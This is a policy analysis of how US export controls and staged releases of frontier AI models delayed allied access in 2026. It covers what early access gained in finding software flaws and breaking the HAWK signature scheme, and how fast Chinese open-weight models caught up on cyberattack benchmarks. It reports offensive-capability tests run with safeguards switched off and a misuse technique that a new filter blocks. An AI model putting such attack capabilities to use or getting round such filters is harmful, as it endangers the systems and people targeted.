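Officials from several countries raised this kind of arrangement with Lutnick over dinner on 15 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France. The "trusted partners" could be countries or companies, a diplomatic source said in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). No ally got a separate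 exemption before the controls ended for everyone.

### How access returned

The US government restored access for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American, according to Chatham House. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter did not mention any change for Fable. Access to Mythos 5 clearly depended on nationality, and this restriction worked because the government only had to approve a short list of organisations, not check millions of users.

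OpenAI used the same method that day for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model. The government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told officials who they were. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the preview was confined to the United States. This excluded foreign customers as effectively as they had been excluded from Fable, although the government had issued no export order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners, and promised general availability "in the coming weeks".

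The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions set in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

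Fable's users got back a slightly more restricted model. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Allies waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic offered it to the EU in early June, but the directive came days later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that on 1 July the European Commission still hoped to get access through Glasswing and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

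EU institutions waited about five months after the April announcement for lasting access to any version of Mythos. How much the delay hurt them depends on how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could do the same work. If it was good enough, a competing American company had ended most of the disadvantage in May.

By then the government had a more regular way to decide who would get access next. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic's Glasswing list and the list for OpenAI's Daybreak programme both needed government approval, under a scheme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The June order rules out a mandatory licence. But Anthropic had a strong reason to take part, because it had just lost its newest product for 19 days and the Commerce Department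 had kept the power to take it away again.

### The dispute over British testing

In the autumn the dispute moved from using models to testing them before release. Such testing lets a government look for dangerous abilities early enough to ask for changes or warn the operators of important systems.

In April, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason for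 withholding it.

The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. The British government pointed to this test and said it was still working with Anthropic. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the news "just the start of what is to come". McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign safety testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety, because the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

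In late September, the White House asked the largest AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving new models to the British institute, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The administration argued that the companies were American and that the United States should test their systems first. The companies did not object.

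Kommersant presents the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a consequence of this request, but the model had come out weeks earlier. Either officials had made the request privately before September, or Anthropic held the model back for its own reasons. A promise from Washington would solve the problem for Britain only if Washington had caused the withholding.

The administration reportedly reversed its position by 11 October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, so the institute would again receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. The ban on early testing lasted less than three weeks, if press reports have the dates right. On 6 October Anthropic had also made Mythos 5.1 easier to obtain for actual use. Security professionals on any of its approved tiers could apply for it through an expanded verification programme, and existing Glasswing members moved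 into one of the three tiers.

### Anthropic's pause in November

The latest restriction came from a developer, Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause did not cover models already on sale.

The pause excludes general customers in the United States and abroad equally, so neither group gets access before the other. Allies could still get access later than the United States if Anthropic gives a new model to approved partners during the pause and most of those partners are American, as they were in April. The length of the pause depends on technical progress that Anthropic itself will judge.

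### How long each exclusion lasted

In the table, an access delay starts when the first outside users got the model, or when access was cut off if people abroad already had it. The testing entries show when the British institute could not examine a model before release, not whether anyone in Britain could use it.

| What allies lost | Model | Who decided, and how | Who was excluded | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
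| Use | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, by choosing members; the White House opposed an earlier expansion | Most organisations outside the United States | At least 8 weeks from 7 April |
| Use | Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by export controls; Anthropic then switched it off for all customers | All customers, though some US agencies reportedly kept access | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July; no delay between American and foreign customers |
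| Use | Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by export controls and then by approving US organisations first | Partners abroad | More than 2 months for ENISA after US organisations regained access on 26 June |
| Use | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone outside a small group of partners in the United States | From 26 June, with general release promised within weeks |
| Use | Anthropic's next frontier models | Anthropic, by its own pause | General customers in every country | From 30 November until its filters improve |
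| Pre-release testing | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, without a public explanation | UK AI Security Institute | The whole period before launch on 1 September |
| Pre-release testing | New models from the largest US developers | White House, by request | UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly from late September to about 11 October |

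## What early access gained

The first members of Project Glasswing got access to Claude Mythos Preview at least eight weeks before most organisations outside the United States. Some of what they did with it is public, because software companies publish the flaws they repair. Secret services publish almost nothing, so their gains are harder to judge, but codebreaking that Anthropic did publicly gives some idea of them.

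### How much stronger Mythos was

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time.

The second was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos completed in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale to the public. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly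 defended networks once it had access to them.

Another test, ExploitBench, scores how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks in a controlled environment. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares the results of four models:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | Approved organisations |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | The public, outside countries that OpenAI does not serve |
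| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | The public, outside countries that Anthropic does not serve |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 21.4 | The public |

A French bank without Mythos could still buy GPT-5.5, which left it about 16 points behind an American bank with Mythos on ExploitBench, while a Chinese bank was about 36 points behind. In practice the French bank's disadvantage was somewhat larger, because the public versions of the American models restrict risky cyber work. But ExploitBench is a narrow test, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a set of 41 flaws in a single piece of browser software. On a broader academic test that Mosk cites, with 898 real flaws, Mythos produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

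The lead on the British simulation also soon changed. By mid-May, GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But by then the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed.

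In February the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, someone eight weeks behind has roughly three-quarters of the leader's capability. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so the gap in April was probably wider for anyone who had neither.

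### The study of Project Glasswing

A test score does not measure whether a company with the model ends up with safer software. To study this, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used the international register of software flaws. Each flaw that a company or researcher discloses gets a standard number, and the register records the date, the product and often who found it. Mosk collected all 176,384 flaws published there between January 2024 and October 2026, and added 720 that appeared only in a Chinese national database.

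The study follows thirteen firms that had early access to Mythos: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Their disclosures might have risen even without the model, so Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in disclosures at these firms with the change over the same months at firms without access. If disclosures tripled in the first group and grew by half in the second, the estimated effect of the model would be a doubling, since 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The estimate is valid only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Mythos.

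The comparison also needed firms that hadn't had access to the model. Large Western companies were a poor choice, because Anthropic didn't name the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June, and any large company could be among them. Chinese companies were safer, because since September 2025 Anthropic has barred any company under majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operates. Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Many of them make the same kinds of products as the Glasswing firms, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment. Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but they publish few flaws in the international register. Adding nine of them brought in only ten more flaws and didn't change the result.

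From April to September 2026, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms'. An average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this meant about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 percent.

Mythos found harder flaws as well as those that are easiest for AI. A model can confirm some errors by making the program crash, but finding a missing permission check requires understanding what the program is supposed to do. Disclosures of both kinds rose by similar amounts. The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving an ID number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

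Mosk tested the main result in several ways. Leaving out any one of the thirteen firms changes it little, and there is no effect when the launch is falsely dated a year earlier. Comparing the thirteen with only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name lowers the rise to about 90 percent. Thirteen firms is a small group, but in most of the tests designed for groups that small, the probability of so large a result occurring by chance is below 0.5 percent.

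Chinese disclosure rules could also have skewed the comparison. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. If it had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and made the Glasswing firms look better. Instead, monthly disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193. Mosk can't rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of public databases.

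The average Glasswing firm went from publishing 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32, which is good evidence that Mythos helped. But flaws credited to outsiders also rose, from 18 a month to 54, accounting for about two-fifths of the total increase. Mosk says that outside researchers did not have Mythos. Many of these outsiders were new to the firms' code, and they may have been using the better public models that appeared in the same months.

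### Repairs, displaced researchers and attacks

Finding more flaws would help little if companies could not repair them in time. Mosk checked repair times using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records how long each repair takes. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms were no slower to repair flaws than before, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent.

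These figures cover only flaws that companies have repaired and disclosed. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk measures an increase of about 470 disclosed flaws a month across all thirteen firms. The number of flaws disclosed is therefore a poor measure of the number found, and the repair teams may have had a long backlog that the register does not show.

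Glasswing also affected outside researchers, who earn a bounty from software makers for each valid flaw they report. After April, they were competing with company staff who had Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were just as likely to stay active. The fall may partly continue an earlier trend, and it amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical specialist in Glasswing code.

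Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably when Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with large non-Chinese companies. A lower share does not by itself mean that attackers exploited fewer flaws. If they exploit 2 flaws out of 100 one month and 2 out of 250 the next, the share falls from 2 percent to 0.8 percent.

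The extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, even though each one tells them where to look. But Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Attacks on Chinese products also come to light much later, so the one-month comparison includes few Chinese cases. Any real reduction may take longer to appear, because attackers were probably still using flaws they had found before April.

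### What this means for allies

The Chinese firms in the comparison had no American models, but allied firms could buy every public one. Mosk's headline figure therefore overstates what an ally lost by not having Mythos.

Two of the study's robustness tests better reflect an ally's position. In one, Mosk separates Mythos from Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic had released in February. This test associates Mythos with a rise of about 63 percent and the release of Opus with another rise of about 57 percent. Allied firms could have had the second gain by paying for Opus. The split is rough because some partners were already using Mythos in March, a month the calculation assigns to Opus.

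The other test compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies up to the end of May, before any of the 26 could have joined. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40 percent relative to this group, but the result is only weakly significant. Even this group is mostly American, though it includes Germany's SAP. Nobody has yet measured the effect on allied firms as a group.

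Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were about 27 percent higher in their first month of access and 68 percent higher in the second. The largest increases came from June onwards, when Anthropic had already expanded the programme abroad. Some of these later disclosures must have begun with discoveries made during the exclusive period, because finding, checking and repairing a flaw takes time. But eight weeks of exclusive access was too short for the firms to gain most of the benefit.

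A company that was not a launch partner could also catch up quickly. Before April, Oracle had published about 28 flaws a month. From June to September it averaged 718 a month, more than Google or Microsoft. The register does not show whether Oracle had joined Glasswing by then or was using another model.

Allies benefited from the American firms' work in any case. A hospital in Lyon that runs Windows can install the same repairs as one in Ohio, and just as soon. The makers of Linux systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE had no access to Mythos, according to Mosk, but they passed on repairs for flaws in Glasswing firms' code as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day. Some of the displaced bounty hunters may have moved on to allied companies' code, which would spread the benefit further.

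American repairs don't fix software that only an ally uses, such as a European grid operator's control programs or a ministry's own databases. That software stays unrepaired until someone examines it. Mosk concludes that releasing a model first to selected firms in selected countries makes a country's security depend partly on its access to that model. The data support this more strongly for China than for France, but it's a fair warning for any ally with a lot of its own old software.

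### What a secret service gains

A secret service can use the same model to protect its own side. In June a claim spread online that Mythos had hacked the NSA. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces it to Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who was relaying a private briefing from the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. Rudd reportedly said that Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* reports an analyst's objection that no official NSA statement confirmed this. If the account is even roughly right, the test was very valuable to the United States, which could start repairing those systems before an enemy had a comparable model. An allied service with similar systems and no access to Mythos would have had to look for its weaknesses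 with less capable tools.

An intelligence service that wants to spy on others keeps the software flaws it finds secret, because the software maker would fix any it reported. A stronger model should help it find more flaws. But Microsoft and Google also have Mythos and are removing flaws from the same products, so the service will lose some of its existing entry points. An ally's service would lose entry points too, and without Mythos it would find replacements more slowly. This follows from how such services work, but no public evidence shows how many entry points any of them has gained or lost.

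The people selling the models say that even a short lead is valuable. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that in cyber operations this "really matters". Chhabra has an interest in saying so, and an ally that buys American models is usually much less than six months behind. A spy may not need the newest model anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, such as default passwords and missing updates.

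Translation and analysis are harder to assess. Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* argues that language models can give decision-makers faster and more relevant intelligence. That is plausible, but it applies to language models in general, not just the newest. Translation can only get so accurate, so a slightly better model may save an analyst only some checking. The newest model is likely to help more with rare languages, or when evidence is scattered across thousands of documents and missing one would change the answer.

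An ally can also run its archive of intercepts through the better model once it gets access. The delay does no harm to a study of how a foreign ministry has changed over ten years, but it could be disastrous if the intercepts concern an attack planned for next week.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of Mythos's work on codebreaking. Mythos had already found mistakes in how programmers had written encryption software, but its later results concerned the mathematics itself. One was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The attack is far too slow to use and does not break the full cipher. Mythos found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An agency with many good mathematicians would therefore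 get more out of such a model than one without.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's other main result was an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update came from the stated sender. Engineers need new signature methods because large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break most current ones. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Its designers came from several countries, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that they included people from two Dutch institutions.

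HAWK had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher then set several copies of Mythos to work on it, with access to the published literature and mathematical software. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed it worked.

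The process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which halved the effective strength of its keys. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's program could recover such a key in under four hours on a single large server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

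Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the result on 28 July. An independent cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). They could have made HAWK safe again by doubling the size of its keys, but small size was one of its main attractions.

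If an intelligence agency had made this discovery and told nobody, it would have gained nothing at first, because no one was using HAWK. NIST would have had to choose it as a standard, and then companies and governments would have had to install it, which would probably have taken years. The agency would also have needed a much better attack to forge signatures with the larger keys.

It would have been hard to keep the secret for that long. The Dutch researchers van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown publicly that a symmetry of this kind would halve HAWK's security, so the remaining step was to find one. Saarinen writes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack well, and lists other attempts from the same summer. In late June, four researchers published what they thought might be an even more damaging attack. Saarinen,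 who works in Finland, spent two days checking it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both on public sale, and found that one of its assumptions failed.

On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, a French team posted its own attack, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. It simplified the underlying problem about half as much as Anthropic's had. With so many people working on HAWK, the secret would probably have lasted months, but it would have needed to last years to be useful.

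Keeping the weakness in HAWK secret would also have put the United States at risk, because NIST chooses standards that American agencies and companies use. If NIST had chosen HAWK, an agency that knew of the weakness and stayed silent would have been letting its own country install weakened signatures, in the hope that no foreign service had a model good enough to notice it.

Early access could have given a more lasting advantage if Mythos had broken an encryption method already in wide use. HAWK only makes signatures, so breaking it would let a spy impersonate someone but not read old messages. An intelligence service that had recorded encrypted messages for years could read all those made with a broken encryption method, even if the method were later replaced. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model makes such a discovery, but does not answer. Even with HAWK, the American government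 is the only one it mentions showing the result to early. Saarinen compares the politics of closed American models to Washington's attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and wants powerful open models for this research.

### Gains that last and gains that expire

The gains from repairing flaws and stealing documents last after the lead in access ends. Other gains from early access end when others get the same model, or when someone repairs the flaw they depend on.

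| Gain | What the leader keeps | What limits or ends the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired software | The repair | New code, which brings new flaws |
| Stolen documents | The copies | Age, as the contents go out of date |
| A secret way into a foreign system | Whatever the service has already copied | A repair by the software maker |
| A broken signature method | The results of past forgeries | Replacement of the method |
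| A broken encryption method | The ability to read messages already recorded | Replacement, which protects only later messages |
| Faster translation and analysis | The benefit of decisions made sooner | Others getting an equally good model |

A secret way into a system may outlast the lead in models or end before it. A service that finds an obscure flaw no one else looks for may be able to use it for years after its rivals have caught up. But if the target's software maker also has Mythos, the flaw may be fixed within a week. Even then, a flaw is not fixed the moment it is discovered. Mosk cites research finding that flaws attackers were already using when they were discovered stayed open for a median of 9 more days and an average of 34.

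Eight weeks of early access is enough to copy a foreign ministry's archive, and may also be enough to learn the names of informants. Getting the same model in the ninth week would not help the ministry protect informants who had already been identified.

Repairs give the leader less of a lasting advantage over its allies than stolen secrets do. Allies also get any repairs to Windows or Chrome. If the repair is to a private American system, an ally can make similar repairs to its own systems once it has the model, and is then just as safe. But it cannot recover anything that attackers took while it was waiting, so the harm from an eight-week delay depends mostly on whether anyone broke in during those weeks.

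## How quickly rival developers catch up

If the US government cuts an ally off from every American developer, the ally may have to wait for a Chinese developer to catch up. Most recent estimates of that wait fall between four and nine months, and differences in method explain much of the spread.

### How to measure the lag

A follower's lag is the number of months between the leader first reaching a given score and the follower reaching it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as matching the leader's result.

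Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. Three Chinese open-weight models later came close to that score or passed it:

| Model | Release date | Score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 |

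Kimi K2.6 was the first Chinese model to catch up if the scores are compared exactly, and GLM-5.1 was the first if they are rounded to the nearest point. The scores have margins of error of several points, so Kimi K2.5 might even qualify under a lenient statistical test, which would make the lag less than six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Counting from GPT-5's release seems unfair because Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5. By 18 November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had clearly exceeded the level Kimi K2.6 later reached. Counting from that date puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind.

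Epoch AI's own estimate follows this logic. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the models as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the leader's.

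This kind of lag measures only how long ago a leader reached the level that rivals now match, so it hardly changes on the day a leader makes a large jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

### Why the answer depends on the test

Tests have produced at least three different estimates of how far the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the leading models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that it performed about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Opus 4.5 and seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a wider set of tests, including mathematics, natural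 sciences and software development, and put the model about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

DeepSeek's model also did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's technical report had suggested. Developers can tune models to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. It gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

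A developer's lag can seem to disappear in the results it selects for its own announcement. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 19 on which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had previewed three weeks earlier, and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* that Kimi K3 also beat both American models in one evaluator's test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. An ally that mainly needs AI to build websites therefore had almost no wait for a comparable model.

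Epoch AI's other reason for thinking its estimate is too low is that leading American developers sometimes keep their best models internal. The estimate could also be too high. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that Chinese developers may also have very good models that they have not shown (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Secret Chinese models do not shorten an excluded ally's wait, though, because the ally needs a follower's model it can use.

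Cost can change which model is the better choice. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from what other providers charge to run an open-weight model. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. For an office with thousands of routine jobs and a small budget, the Chinese models may have been better. The saving is less useful on hard tasks. One full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek. About seventy DeepSeek attempts would therefore cost the same as one Claude attempt, but they would achieve little if the model kept failing at the same step.

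### The newest estimates

AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has more of those tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. But it warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

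In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the longest was the wait for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. The difference between this average and Epoch AI's four months for open-weight models in 2026 does not show that China has nearly halved its lag, because the four-month figure comes from a more lenient test of equality and covers a different period. Using a method closer to the 2026 one, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models were three months behind on average up to October 2025. On that comparison, the open-weight lag has grown slightly.

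Several widely quoted figures are differences in score, which do not translate directly into time. The Stanford AI Index 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 percent and also called it the lowest on record. Stanford had published a lower figure than either in April, so these records evidently use different measures.

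A small percentage difference in scores can represent a long time in development. GPT-5.5 scored only 5.5 percent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI needed eight and a half months to make that improvement.

The estimates from November are higher. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models may in future fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is a judgement, but he sees unreleased American models.

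| Estimate | Who trails whom | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Open-weight models behind the best closed ones | 4 months; 6 under a stricter test | January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Two Chinese open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months | Models from April and June 2026 |
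| CAISI, five fields, reported by The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind leading American models | About 8 months | Model from April 2026 |
| Stanford AI Index, reported by Caixin Global | Best Chinese model behind best American one | 2.7 percent in score | Published April 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by ChinaTechNews | Chinese models behind American ones | 6 percent in score | June 2026 |
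| Amodei, judgement | Chinese models behind American ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | November 2026 |
| Ahmed, outlook | Chinese models behind competitors | Up to 9 months | November 2026 |

Judging by the measured lags, rival developers seem to take four to eight months to catch up in general ability. They may take longer on the most difficult cybersecurity work, and the best public evidence on this is a test of Kimi K3.

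### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench (CAISI, 2026), compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

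The difference was greatest for the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. For a spy who needs full control of a machine, Kimi K3 is therefore much less than half as useful as those models.

Kimi K3 came closer in the simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, had averaged 11. Chinese developers thus gained six steps in about a month, so the size of the lag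 can depend heavily on when it is measured.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Customers without special clearance can't use all of that capability, so the scores overstate the gap between Kimi K3 and what those customers can use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison also rests on a small set of tests.

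### The forecast of "months"

In a joint warning about AI and hacking on 22 June, a month before these results, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included officials from the NSA and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of restricted frontier models to become broadly available within the year, whatever the developers did to limit access. The warning cited no classified evidence for this.

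Part of the forecast came true within five weeks. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a model that can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has initial access. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the same attack.

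The ability to write the most serious exploits had not spread as far by July. In June, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, had said that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier models. The "weeks" estimate was wrong for this kind of work. CyberScoop put the usual lag of open models at six to eight months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, that lag would end between October and December. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within that period, on 5 November, but the model was still 12 points behind the leader on the harder version of Artificial Analysis' general index. Repeating the July tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the fairest check of the agencies' forecast.

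### Why Chinese models limit the lead over allies

A French ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model whatever Washington decides. For any task the ministry is willing and able to give such a model, America's lead over France can last no longer than its lead over China's open-weight models. To extend its lead over France, Washington would have to slow Chinese developers or persuade France not to use their models.

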